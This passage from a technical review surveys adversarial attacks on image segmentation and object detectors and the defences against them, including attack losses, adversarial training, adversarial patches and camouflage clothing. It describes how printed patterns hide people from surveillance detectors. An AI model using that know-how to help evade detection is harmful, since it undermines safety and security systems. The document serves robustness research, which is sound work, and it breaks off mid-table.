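The two scores can differ widely. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024) reports that 74% of pixels in the Pascal VOC validation images are background. A model that labelled every pixel "background" would have a pixel accuracy of 74%. Its IoU would be 74% for background and zero for each of the 20 object classes, so its mIoU would be 3.5%.

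### Losses that ignore pixels already wrong

To make a segmentation model fail everywhere, one perturbation has to change the labels of 100,000 pixels or more. Cross-entropy, the usual labelling loss, is poorly suited to this because its gradient is largest where the model is already wrong, as with a detector's boxes. One remedy is to cap the loss, as CWAT does for detectors. SegPGD, an attack from 2022, starts with only the correctly labelled pixels and gradually gives weight to the others. CosPGD weights each pixel more heavily the closer its prediction is to the correct answer.

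Croce and colleagues proposed three further losses. One is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's probabilities $p$ for a pixel and the correct answer $e_y$, which is 1 for the correct class $y$ and 0 for all others:

$$\ell_{\text{JS}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(e_y\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + e_y)$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The derivative with respect to the raw score of the correct class is:

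$$\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{JS}}}{\partial u_y} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_y\,(1-p_y)\,\log\frac{p_y}{1+p_y}$$

This goes to zero as $p_y$ does, so a badly mislabelled pixel has almost no influence on the next step.

The masked loss removes mislabelled pixels altogether:

$$\ell_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{1}\left[\arg\max_k u_k = y\right]\cdot\left(-\log p_y\right)$$

The term in brackets is 1 while the model's top-scoring class is the correct one, and 0 otherwise. The table compares the size of the derivative for four pixels, assuming that the model mislabels the last two:

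| Probability of the correct class | Cross-entropy | Jensen-Shannon | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| 60% | 0.400 | 0.118 | 0.400 |
| 30% (mislabelled) | 0.700 | 0.154 | 0 |
| 1% (mislabelled) | 0.990 | 0.023 | 0 |

The worst pixel has 99 times the influence of the best one with cross-entropy, but only about 7 times with the Jensen-Shannon loss.

With the masked loss, once a pixel drops out of the loss, a later step can accidentally restore its correct label, so the attack may go back and forth. Croce and colleagues suggest that this problem matters most at small budgets, where many mislabelled pixels stay close to the decision boundary. In their tests, the Jensen-Shannon loss was usually better at small budgets and the masked loss at large ones.

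### Attacking mean IoU

An attacker can't directly minimise mIoU one image at a time, because it depends on the whole test set. Croce and colleagues therefore attack an upper bound on it. For a class $s$, let $TP_s$ be the number of its pixels that the model labels correctly, $FN_s$ the number that it misses, and $FP_s$ the number of other pixels that it wrongly gives this label. The class has $N_s = TP_s + FN_s$ pixels in total, so:

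$$\text{IoU}_s = \frac{TP_s}{N_s + FP_s} \;\le\; \frac{TP_s}{N_s}$$

Removing $FP_s$ never increases the denominator, so the fraction cannot fall. The right-hand side is the accuracy on that class, so averaging over the classes shows that mIoU never exceeds class-balanced accuracy. If an attack lowers class-balanced accuracy to 10%, mIoU is at most 10%.

Each correctly labelled pixel adds $1/N_s$ to the accuracy of its class. If a dataset has 740,000 background pixels and 10,000 bird pixels, one bird pixel counts as much as 74 background pixels. The third loss uses these weights:

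$$\ell_{\text{balanced}} = \frac{1}{N_y}\,\ell_{\text{mask}}$$

The counts come from the training images, so the attack uses no information about the test set. Unlike CWAT, which balances classes within each image, this loss balances them across the dataset and gives a rare class extra weight wherever it appears.

### The SEA ensemble

The Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) runs all three losses for 300 steps each, adapting the step size, and keeps the most harmful result. It starts with twice the allowed perturbation budget because attacks confined to the real budget from the start sometimes got stuck. It reduces this to 1.5 times the real budget after 90 steps and to the real budget after another 90.

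These are the scores of one robust model on Pascal VOC, as pixel accuracy / mIoU. On clean images it scored 92.7 / 75.2.

| Attack | Budget 8 | Budget 12 |
|---|---|---|
| CosPGD | 77.8 / 47.3 | 56.6 / 26.4 |
| SegPGD | 74.2 / 41.4 | 45.3 / 15.8 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 73.9 / 41.3 | 38.6 / 15.1 |
| Masked | 74.0 / 40.6 | 31.5 / 10.3 |
| Balanced masked | 77.4 / 38.4 | 36.9 / 6.7 |
| SEA | 71.7 / 34.6 | 28.1 / 5.5 |

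The balanced loss does what its derivation promises. It leaves more pixels correct than the plain masked loss but lowers mIoU further.

The comparison is not quite fair to the older attacks, because CosPGD and SegPGD ran with ordinary PGD and a fixed step size. In *TsallisPGD*, Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave every attack the same adaptive steps and shrinking budget. At a budget of 12, CosPGD then reduced the same model's pixel accuracy to 34.6%, compared with 56.6% in the earlier test. At a budget of 8, SegPGD and CosPGD were slightly stronger than the Jensen-Shannon loss. Much of the improvement credited to the new losses therefore came from better optimisation. Plain cross-entropy was still clearly weaker, leaving 53.1% of pixels correct at a budget of 12.

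Matyasko and colleagues also propose an attack that multiplies each pixel's cross-entropy gradient by $p_y^{1-q}$. It starts with $q = -2$, where pixels with a 75% probability for the correct class have the most influence, and ends at $q = 1$, which is ordinary cross-entropy. At a budget of 8, it reduced the robust model to 72.8 / 39.0. Combining several fixed values of $q$ reduced this to 71.2 / 36.3, only half a point below SEA's pixel accuracy. The 2024 robustness figures have therefore held up well so far. But SEA includes no gradient-free attacks, so it could overrate a defence that hides its gradients.

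### DDC-AT and training from a robust backbone

DDC-AT (dynamic divide-and-conquer adversarial training), a defence from 2021, sorts pixels into groups and uses extra network branches to handle them during training. Under SEA, its pixel accuracy on Pascal VOC fell from about 93% to 0.2% at a budget of 2 and to 0.0% at a budget of 8. Matyasko and colleagues found some protection at a much smaller budget of 0.5, where their DDC-AT model labelled 28.1% of pixels correctly, compared with 4.3% for an undefended model.

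Croce and colleagues then trained their own models, starting with a backbone that was already robust on ImageNet, as Li and colleagues did for detectors. They call this PIR-AT (pre-trained ImageNet robust adversarial training). It trains only on attacked images, made with five PGD steps, plain cross-entropy and a budget of 4. Training with the new attack losses brought no improvement. They had expected this, because a loss that ignores badly mislabelled pixels does little to correct them.

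The table compares ordinary and robust ConvNeXt-T backbones. ADE20K is a harder dataset with 150 classes. Scores are pixel accuracy / mIoU, and the attack is SEA.

| Dataset and backbone | Epochs | Clean | Budget 4 | Budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, ordinary | 50 | 91.9 / 73.1 | 86.7 / 59.0 | 65.3 / 28.2 |
| VOC, robust | 50 | 92.7 / 75.2 | 88.6 / 64.9 | 71.7 / 34.6 |
| VOC, ordinary | 300 | 92.8 / 75.5 | 88.6 / 64.8 | 71.5 / 35.1 |
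| ADE20K, ordinary | 128 | 68.0 / 26.1 | 52.2 / 12.8 | 24.6 / 3.3 |
| ADE20K, robust | 32 | 68.8 / 25.2 | 56.2 / 13.7 | 30.6 / 5.0 |
| ADE20K, robust | 128 | 70.5 / 31.7 | 55.5 / 17.2 | 26.4 / 4.9 |

An epoch is one pass through the training images. On VOC, the ordinary backbone caught up after six times as many epochs, so the robust one mainly saved training time. On ADE20K, training for 32 epochs from the robust backbone gave better scores under attack than training for 128 from the ordinary one. These figures leave out the training needed to make the backbone robust, but suitable robust backbones are free to download.

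The backbone mattered even more with a weaker training attack. After 50 epochs of training on VOC with two PGD steps, the model with the ordinary backbone had a pixel accuracy of 2.6% at a budget of 4, compared with 86.7% for the model with the robust backbone.

The difference between DDC-AT's 0.0% and PIR-AT's 71.7% is partly due to the choice of network. DDC-AT uses PSPNet, an older segmentation design, with a ResNet-50 backbone. When Croce and colleagues applied their own method to that network, it scored 50.6 / 11.2 at a budget of 8, a large improvement over zero, but most objects are still lost.

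### Training on half clean images

DDC-AT and SegPGD-AT (adversarial training with the SegPGD attack) both train on batches that are half clean and half attacked. Such models lost so little accuracy on clean images that Halmosi and colleagues suspected they were not robust. They tested 22 defended models at a budget of 8 with ten attacks, including an earlier version of SEA that used four losses, and kept the most harmful result for each image.

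They also trained versions of the PGD and SegPGD models on attacked images only. These are the results for PSPNet on Pascal VOC, with each cell giving the score on clean images and then under attack:

| Training | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | Accuracy on object pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.9 → 0.0 | 68.9 → 0.0 | 87.6 → 0.0 |
| DDC-AT | 91.4 → 0.0 | 67.5 → 0.0 | 87.0 → 0.0 |
| PGD, half clean | 91.2 → 0.5 | 66.7 → 0.1 | 86.7 → 0.0 |
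| PGD, all attacked | 79.3 → 39.3 | 24.3 → 5.4 | 40.6 → 8.2 |
| SegPGD, half clean | 88.2 → 0.2 | 51.6 → 0.0 | 67.3 → 0.0 |
| SegPGD, all attacked | 79.1 → 46.2 | 23.3 → 5.9 | 38.5 → 9.1 |

Every model trained on half clean images scored close to zero on both VOC and the street scenes of Cityscapes. The experiment doesn't show why. A network trained on both clean and adversarial images may learn to tell them apart, as RobustDet does by design, and a new kind of attack could then defeat it.

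Training only on attacked images helped, but the resulting models performed poorly on clean images. They were only about 5 points more accurate than a model that labels everything "background", and they mislabelled most object pixels. Removing the clean images is also not always enough, since the two-step model that scored 2.6% in Croce and colleagues' tests had trained on attacked images alone.

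A weaker attack could easily have hidden these failures. On Cityscapes, one setting of DAG, the 2017 attack by Xie and colleagues, lowered a DDC-AT model's score only from 49.6 to 45.3. An attack using plain cross-entropy and a better optimiser lowered it to 1.1.

Some newer work still trains on both clean and attacked images. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds the loss on clean images to the loss on attacked ones. Its attack first targets correctly labelled pixels whose confidence is below 80%, then more confident ones, on the theory that errors spread to neighbouring pixels. It also gives object pixels more weight than background pixels.

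On VOC, their seven-step version reached an mIoU of 71.5 on clean images and 26.6 under 20-step PGD, compared with 65.8 and 25.1 for training with ordinary PGD. The gain on clean images is substantial, but the robustness figure is doubtful. The model scored 39.9 after 10 attack steps and 26.6 after 20, so more steps would probably lower the score further. Song and colleagues list a value of 0.001 that appears to be the step size. If the test attack used it on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, 20 steps could change a pixel value by only 5 out of 255, less than the budget of 8. They did not test the model with SEA.

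### Large objects protected, small ones lost

PIR-AT models did much better in Halmosi and colleagues' tests. A version with the slightly larger ConvNeXt-S backbone kept 70.6% of all pixels correct under attack and 55.5% of object pixels. But the usual way of computing mIoU gives large objects most of the influence, because it adds up the pixels of a class over all images before dividing. Halmosi and colleagues therefore also computed IoU for each image separately and averaged the results:

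$$\text{class-wise} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{\sum_n TP_{cn}}{\sum_n \left(TP_{cn}+FP_{cn}+FN_{cn}\right)}$$

$$\text{image-wise} = \frac{1}{NC}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{TP_{cn}}{TP_{cn}+FP_{cn}+FN_{cn}}$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes and $N$ the number of images.

Suppose one image contains a bird of 90,000 pixels and another contains a bird of 1,000 pixels. If a model finds 81,000 pixels of the large bird, misses the small one and makes no other errors, the class-wise IoU for birds is 81,000/91,000, or 89%. The image-wise IoU is the average of 90% and 0%, or 45%.

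For the PIR-AT model with a ConvNeXt-T backbone, the two scores were similar on clean images, 72.1 class-wise and 74.1 image-wise. Under attack, the class-wise score was 32.8 and the image-wise score was 13.2. Halmosi and colleagues concluded that the model protects large objects and sacrifices small ones. Example images support this. In one, the attack erased the small birds completely but left much of a large bird in place.

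The image-wise score can also be low for other reasons. If a model gives a few stray pixels the label of a class that isn't in the image, the IoU for that class is zero, however well it labels the rest. The score also depends on whether the background is included. With it, PIR-AT and the SegPGD model trained only on attacked images both scored 13.3 under attack. Without it, PIR-AT scored 7.3 and the SegPGD model 3.6. PIR-AT therefore still defended objects better, but neither model correctly segmented much of the objects in a typical image.

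### Are more accurate models more robust?

Most segmentation models in use have had no adversarial training, and better accuracy on unaltered images has not made them robust. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* covers 76 segmentation models and 61 detectors in 6,139 evaluations. Under 20-step attacks with a budget of 8, almost all the segmentation models failed completely, so the test could not rank them. But under attacks that limit the total size of the change (its ℓ2 norm), the more accurate models tended to be more robust.

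Mask2Former, a transformer-based model, seemed slightly more robust than the others under 20 steps of PGD. In the benchmark's next comparison, which used 40 steps and a budget of only 2, its mIoU fell to 0.35, lower than the 3.8 of SegFormer, another transformer-based model. Mask2Former had seemed more robust only because it was harder to attack in a few steps.

For detectors, the benchmark found no clear link between accuracy on clean images and accuracy under attack, but it used only general-purpose attacks, which may miss weaknesses specific to detectors. Higher accuracy on clean images did correlate with better performance under common corruptions such as noise, blur and snow. Artificial corruptions were also a useful proxy for real conditions, since segmentation models trained on Cityscapes that performed well under them on average also tended to do well on real street scenes at night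 or in fog, rain and snow.

The benchmark's appendix still lists an mIoU of 23.0 for DDC-AT under 10-step CosPGD at a budget of 8, next to 34.6 for PIR-AT under SEA. Because SEA is a much stronger attack, the two defences look far closer than they are.

Recent segmentation models that accept text prompts have similar weaknesses. SAM 3 outlines whatever concept a user names, and part of the model predicts whether that concept is in the image. *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (2026) identifies this prediction as a target for universal attacks. Combining several prompts, retraining the model's output layers and smoothing results over time did not restore SAM 3's robustness without drawbacks.

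## Printed patches and patterned clothing

An attack that shifts every pixel value by up to 8 out of 255 has to alter the image after the camera captures it. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* that this requires hacking into the camera system. Someone who wants to avoid a surveillance camera or hide a stop sign from passing cars rarely has that access, but can easily wear patterned clothes or put a sticker on the sign.

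### What a physical attacker can change

An adversarial patch is an area whose pattern the attacker may choose freely, while the rest of the scene stays as it is. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, write the attacked image as:

$$x' = M \odot A(P) + (1 - M) \odot x$$

$P$ is the pattern, and $A$ scales, rotates and places it in the image $x$. The mask $M$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The attacker is now limited in how much of the image they may change, rather than in how much they may change each pixel. AdvPatch, a widely used attack from 2019, places a square patch on each person, with sides 20% as long as the diagonal of the person's box. In a box of 100 by 200 pixels, the patch is about 45 pixels wide and covers a tenth of the box.

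Like a universal perturbation, a printed pattern has to work in images the attacker has never seen, and at different distances and in different light. AdvPatch therefore optimises one pattern over many training images, with random changes of position, rotation, brightness and contrast. It lowers the highest detection score in each image, and extra loss terms favour smooth patterns and printable colours.

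Clothing gives the attacker a larger area than a patch. AdvTexture (2022) repeats a pattern across the cloth so that it works from all sides. AdvCaT (2023) optimises clothing on a 3D model of a person and makes it look like ordinary camouflage. In physical tests, AdvTiles (2026) succeeded more than 90% of the time at most viewing angles, while AdvCaT's success varied widely with the angle. Adding a thermal camera does not always prevent these attacks. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) describes clothes that hid volunteers from several detectors that combine visible and thermal images.

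### How PBCAT trains a detector

*PBCAT* adapts adversarial training to this threat. It combines a strong change to a small part of each object with a faint change to the whole image:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{|\delta_p| \le 64,\; |\delta_g| \le 4} L(\theta,\; x + M \odot \delta_p + \delta_g,\; y)\right]$$

Here $\delta_p$ is the patch perturbation, $\delta_g$ is the faint global one, and both limits are on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. The mask $M$ comes from four steps:

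1. Decide at random, with a probability of 50%, whether an object gets a patch. This keeps some objects unpatched, to protect accuracy on ordinary ones.
2. Choose a random position for a square patch inside the object's box, usually near the centre. Its side is 28% of the box's diagonal.
3. Divide the patch into 64 sub-patches and compute the average size of the loss gradient in each.
4. Keep the 32 sub-patches with the largest gradients, where a change affects the loss most, and leave the others unaltered.

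In a box of 100 by 200 pixels, the full patch is 63 pixels wide and covers 20% of the box. Half of that area remains after the selection.

Placing each patch at a random position in its box prevents the detector from learning to find the patch and centre its predicted box on it. If every patch were in the middle of its box, the detector could use this shortcut to lower the training loss while learning little about finding people, and the shortcut would fail on a real patch worn off-centre. The patch's width is still a clue to the size of the box, because it is a fixed fraction of the box's diagonal. Dropping half of the sub-patches and leaving half of the objects unpatched probably make that clue less useful.

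Using the gradient to choose sub-patches also saves computation. Some earlier methods for classifiers test several patch positions at every attack step. *PBCAT* calculates that one of these methods would need 7 × 10 × (1 + 4) = 350 passes through the network for an image with seven objects, using ten attack steps and four candidate positions. PBCAT needs one pass per weight update because it uses free adversarial training. It also starts from a robust backbone.

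### What PBCAT scored

The researchers trained a Faster R-CNN on all 80 COCO classes and tested it on people. They used photographs from the Inria dataset for AdvPatch, and a 3D figure placed in front of real backgrounds for the two clothing attacks. All the attacks were adaptive, meaning that they were designed with full knowledge of the defence. These are some of the AP scores:

| Defence | Clean photographs | AdvPatch | Clean 3D scenes | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
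|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| FNC | 96.8 | 53.0 | 81.9 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Jedi | 92.3 | 64.4 | 88.1 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| MTD | 92.3 | 54.6 | 89.4 | 1.4 | 34.5 |
| Li and colleagues' recipe | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

The comparison included ten defences that don't rely on adversarial training against small pixel changes. Among them are Jedi, which paints over areas with unusually disordered pixels, and FNC, which caps the strength of the network's internal features. None scored above 6.0 against either clothing attack. Li and colleagues' method, which trains only on faint changes to the whole image, scored much higher than all ten. PBCAT scored higher still, by 29.7 points against AdvTexture and 16.8 against AdvCaT.

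PBCAT scored 0.8 points lower than the undefended detector on clean photographs and 6.1 points higher on clean 3D scenes. The 0.8-point loss is much smaller than the 20 points or more that MTD and CWAT lost on VOC. But both of PBCAT's test sets contain only people, a common and relatively easy class, so the loss may be larger for other classes.

On COCO, with small patches on objects of every class, PBCAT scored 37.8 mAP, compared with 30.7 for Li and colleagues' recipe and 18.4 without a defence. It also helped on other detectors, though less evenly. With PBCAT, FCOS scored 55.1 against AdvTexture and 26.0 against AdvCaT, while DN-DETR scored 16.8 and 56.8. Against AdvPatch, FCOS with PBCAT scored 58.0, 28.1 points above Li and colleagues' recipe but only 4.1 above the undefended FCOS.

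The evidence from physical tests is more limited. The PBCAT-trained detector found the wearers in most frames of four videos of people in AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothing. The videos came from the teams that developed those attacks, who had made the clothes before PBCAT existed, so this was not an adaptive test.

### Which parts of PBCAT mattered

Training on patches alone failed completely, as the AP scores for different versions of the method show:

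| Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Faint global change only (Li and colleagues) | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Square patches and global change | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Random half of sub-patches and global change | 59.0 | 14.2 | 47.0 |
| Half with largest gradients and global change (PBCAT) | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

The detector trained on square patches alone scored slightly lower under AdvPatch than one with no defence at all. Adding square patches to the global change helped against AdvPatch but hurt against both kinds of clothing. Only the gradient-based selection improved all three scores. (Two of the paper's ablation tables give 63.3 instead of 60.2 for the full method against AdvTexture.)

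Larger training patches would cover more of a person's clothing, but the researchers found that they made training collapse, with slow progress and poor robustness. In a test with 16 sub-patches per patch, raising the patch's side from 28% to 57% of the box's diagonal cut the score against AdvTexture from 50.8 to 24.6, and even the score against AdvPatch from 78.3 to 63.4. The researchers suspect that the network has too little capacity and that large patches destroy too much of the object. In the box of 100 by 200 pixels, the larger patch would be 127 pixels wide, wider than the person, so even half of it would hide much of what the detector has to learn. The faint global change covers the whole object but leaves it recognisable.

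PBCAT is sensitive to the share of sub-patches it keeps. Keeping 70% instead of 50% lowered the AdvTexture score from 60.2 to 19.0, and keeping 30% lowered it to 43.7. The researchers compared these settings on the same three attacks they used for the main results, so the main scores may be somewhat too high.

A less restricted attack might also lower these scores. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) optimised every pixel of a clothing texture on a 3D model, without requiring it to look like camouflage. Against this attack, a Faster R-CNN trained with Li and colleagues' recipe scored 5.97 AP, far below the 30.5 and 39.6 in *PBCAT*'s tests.

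They then printed a single shirt and pair of trousers designed to defeat many defences at once. In videos of two people turning in circles, the outfit hid the wearer from the undefended detector in 96% of frames. It hid the wearer from each of nine defended detectors, which did not include PBCAT, in more than 64% of frames.

### Defences that find and remove the patch

Most other defences clean up the image before detection and leave the detector unchanged. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 patch defences using 13 attacks, 11 detectors and a dataset of 94,000 images with 94 kinds of patch. The comparison does not include PBCAT. For six of the defences, the table gives the AP for detecting people under attacks meant to hide them. The mean is over all detectors and attacks, and was 30.7 without a defence.

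| Defence | Method | Mean AP | Lowest AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | Uses a generative model to find areas unlike ordinary images | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | Finds areas that differ from their surroundings, then outlines them with a segmentation model | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | Detects patches with a specially trained detector | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| LGS | Smooths areas where pixel values change sharply | 71.6 | 29.6 |
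| SAC | Outlines patches with a trained segmentation model | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| DIFFender | Locates patches with a diffusion model, a type of image generator | 56.2 | 12.0 |

In the ordinary test, the attackers knew the detector but not the defence. When Zheng and colleagues let them know the defence as well, many of these methods did much worse. SAC was easy to bypass, and LGS weakened when the attack was changed to favour smooth patterns. DIFFender held up better than NutNet, although it had scored 20 points lower in the ordinary test. PAD was largely unaffected.

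Zheng and colleagues explain that PAD's large segmentation model makes useful gradients hard to obtain, and that DIFFender's randomness has a similar effect. This protection is weak, since an attacker may find a way to search without exact gradients. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image, which is far too slow for a vehicle. In tests with printed patches, PAD did worse than several defences it had beaten in the digital tests, because it often mistook people for patches and removed them.

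Patches that resemble natural pictures, such as one of a dog, are also difficult to defend against. PAD raised AP by 34 points under AdvPatch but by only 10 to 13 points under two attacks with natural-looking patches. The gain is smaller partly because natural-looking patches are weaker and leave an undefended detector with an AP above 70, so there is less to recover. Zheng and colleagues also found that these patches differ statistically from the ones defences usually learn from.

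Retraining on the new, more varied dataset improved two defences against AdvCloak, an attack absent from that dataset. SAC's score rose from 4.2 to 71.3, while Ad-YOLO's rose only from 18.3 to 22.4.

The benefit of FNC also depends on patch size. FNC raised AP under AdvPatch from 37 to at least 53, but the benefit disappeared when Zhang, Hu and colleagues made the patch 1.5 times as wide and optimised it against FNC.

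Zhang, Chang and colleagues combine image clean-up with adversarial training. Their method splits an image into coarse and fine detail and blurs areas where the contrast exceeds a threshold, because adversarial patterns usually have more contrast than ordinary surfaces at most scales. It then passes the result to a detector trained with Li and colleagues' recipe. An attacker can stay below the threshold only by using a fainter pattern, which the trained detector resists better. Under adaptive attacks, the combination scored more than 21 AP points higher than the earlier defences in their comparison.

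### When the attack differs from the one in training

Training on a fixed collection of patches takes less computation than generating new attacks throughout training, but it may achieve little. In *IPG*, Lee, Na and colleagues (2025) trained a YOLOv5 detector on images with 50 ready-made patches, and the success rate of those patches fell from 62.1% to 16.2%. When they ran the attack again on the newly trained detector, the new patches succeeded 58.8% of the time, only 3 points less than with no defence. The detector had mostly learned to resist the 50 patches used in training, although Lee and colleagues present the result as an improvement in its inherent robustness.

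The kind of object also matters. Wu and colleagues trained one detector against patches on stop signs and tested it on other objects. They counted an attack as successful if the detector missed the object, mislabelled it or placed its box badly. These are some of the success rates, in per cent, with their own defence, AdROD, in the last column:

| Object and patch | No defence | Trained on stop signs | AdROD |
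|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, SysAdv patch | 72.8 | 19.0 | 19.5 |
| Person, rectangular patch | 68.5 | 67.6 | 17.2 |
| Person, square patch | 58.7 | 64.6 | 8.8 |
| Traffic light, wide patch | 72.9 | 48.3 | 20.2 |
| Car, fixed patch | 91.3 | 61.4 | 24.7 |

Training on stop signs worked well for stop signs, helped somewhat for traffic lights and cars, and didn't help for people. It was also less effective against a different type of attack on stop signs. When Wu and colleagues covered the whole sign with a faint, semi-transparent pattern instead of a solid patch, the detector trained on stop signs did worse than AdROD. Every detector did poorly when the pattern's opacity was above 30%.

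Patch removal has the same weakness. SAC reduced the attack success rate on people to 12.4% for square patches but only to 63.5% for rectangular ones.

These results point to a weakness of narrow training more than of adversarial training in general. PBCAT trains on 80 classes and improved robustness to clothing that was not used in its training, so a broader mix of objects and perturbations can reduce the mismatch.

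AdROD defends against patches without training on attacks. For each video frame, a small network uses random numbers to vary the detector's weights, creating ten slightly different detectors. Each detector processes the image with its pixels shuffled within 4-by-4 blocks, in an order it was trained to handle. A patch that fools one detector is then less likely to fool the others. Against patches on stop signs, varying the weights alone reduced the attack's success rate from about 70% to 61%, shuffling alone reduced it to 50%, and both together reduced it to 20%.

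AdROD accepts low-confidence boxes only where the ten detectors disagree most, because a patch tends to fool some of them and not others. Keeping every object that any of them finds would produce many false alarms. AdROD then combines the accepted boxes with the original detector's output. Its clean mAP on COCO was 54.1, compared with 56.2 for the undefended detector.

AdROD's main drawback is that it is slow. On a small computer of the kind used in vehicles, it processes 5.4 frames a second, compared with 66.9 for the undefended detector. A second version creates the extra detectors only after a tracked object suddenly disappears. It runs at about full speed when there is no attack and at 13.9 frames a second during one, but it can't help with an object that the detector never found.

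Wu and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows everything except the random numbers. The highest success rate was 25.7%, compared with 19.5% for an attack that ignored the defence. These attacks may not have been as strong as possible. Patches optimised against ten sampled detectors were weaker than those optimised against two, although using more detectors gives the attacker more information about AdROD. The ten-detector patches also succeeded less often against the undefended detector, 22% of the time compared with 62%, which suggests that the optimisation had not found good patches.

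### Aerial images with little training data

PBCAT was trained on more than 118,000 images, but a detector for a single street camera may have only a few hundred labelled images to train on. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) had 780 training images of a street seen from above and wanted to detect cars that had an adversarial patch on the roof. They tried fine-tuning with adversarial training, but it was unstable and gave poor results.

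ARMOR puts patches of random pixels, rather than optimised patches, on the cars. It also paints everything outside the labelled boxes black, so the detector has to rely on the cars. Training on such images alone would teach the detector that anything not black is a car, so a final phase mixes in the original images.

Wang and colleagues mainly measured the detector's average confidence for real cars, which usually has to exceed 0.5 for a detection. The table shows the effect of adding each step, with the attack optimised against each version of the detector:

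| Training | Confidence, clean | Confidence, attacked | AP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with simulated weather | 0.96 | 0.14 | 95 |
| Random patches added | 0.96 | 0.25 | 92 |
| Black backgrounds added | 0.81 | 0.59 | 30 |
| Final mixed phase added (ARMOR) | 0.92 | 0.62 | 97 |

The black backgrounds contributed most of the gain in confidence, and the final phase removed the false alarms they caused. With the other defences, confidence fell to between 0.14 and 0.30. PAD, one of these defences, failed against a patch that was optimised for the plain fine-tuned detector and not adapted to PAD. The strongest of several further attacks on ARMOR lowered its confidence to 0.48, just under the usual threshold.

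Measured by AP, however, ARMOR beat ordinary fine-tuning by only 2 points, because the ordinary detector still ranked most cars above its false alarms, though with very low confidence. A much lower confidence threshold would have recovered many of the missed cars in these 63 test images, but an operator would have to know in advance to lower it, and it might cause false alarms elsewhere.

With a printed patch on a real car's roof, average confidence was 0.75 for ARMOR and 0.38 for ordinary fine-tuning. With moving toy cars, which appeared blurred, ARMOR's confidence without a patch was 0.65, compared with 0.95 for ordinary fine-tuning, probably because ARMOR had learned to depend on details that the blur removed. With the patch, ARMOR's confidence was still higher, at 0.59 compared with 0.23.

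## Detectors with bounded sensitivity or guaranteed detections

A robustness score measured with particular attacks is only an upper limit on a model's robustness, as the re-tests of RobustDet and DDC-AT showed. Certification replaces the attack with a proof that no change within a stated budget can alter a given result. For detectors, the existing proofs cover small budgets, small networks or a single patch, and most need heavy computation. Another approach, which needs less computation, limits how strongly the network can react to any change in its input. It has made detectors harder to attack but has not yet produced a proof.

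### Median smoothing

Randomized smoothing certifies a classifier by running it on many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and returning the most common label. A small change to the image can change the share of copies given each label only slightly, because the noisy copies of the original and altered images overlap heavily. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls the technique the state of the art in certification, since it works on large networks of any design. But taking the most common answer does not work for box coordinates, because they are numbers that differ slightly from copy to copy.

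Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, take the median of each coordinate instead. Let $h_p(x)$ be the value below which a share $p$ of a coordinate's values fall, over all noisy copies of image $x$. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, then for every change $\delta$ with an ℓ2 norm below $\epsilon$:

$$h_{\underline{p}}(x) \le h_p(x+\delta) \le h_{\overline{p}}(x)$$

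$$\underline{p} = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \overline{p} = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Chiang and colleagues used a budget $\epsilon$ of 0.36 and noise $\sigma$ of 0.25, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, so $\epsilon/\sigma$ is 1.44. For the median, $p$ is 0.5 and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is zero, so the bounds are $\Phi(-1.44)$ = 7.5% and $\Phi(1.44)$ = 92.5%. Whatever the attacker does within the budget, the median stays between the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles of the values on the original image.

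Suppose the left edge of a box follows a bell curve across the noisy copies, with a median of 200 pixels and a standard deviation of 5. The two percentiles are 192.8 and 207.2, so an attack can move the median by at most 7.2 pixels. Averaging would give a much weaker guarantee, because its bound depends on the whole range of possible values. In an image 400 pixels wide, an average of 200 could move to anywhere between 30 and 370.

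Once every edge has a lower and an upper limit, the worst possible box is easy to find. It always has each edge at one of its two limits, so there are only 2⁴ = 16 boxes to check. The table gives the lowest IoU for two square objects, assuming that the median box fits the object exactly:

| Standard deviation of each edge | Largest movement | Lowest IoU, object 100 pixels wide | Lowest IoU, object 30 pixels wide |
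|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 2.9 pixels | 0.89 | 0.65 |
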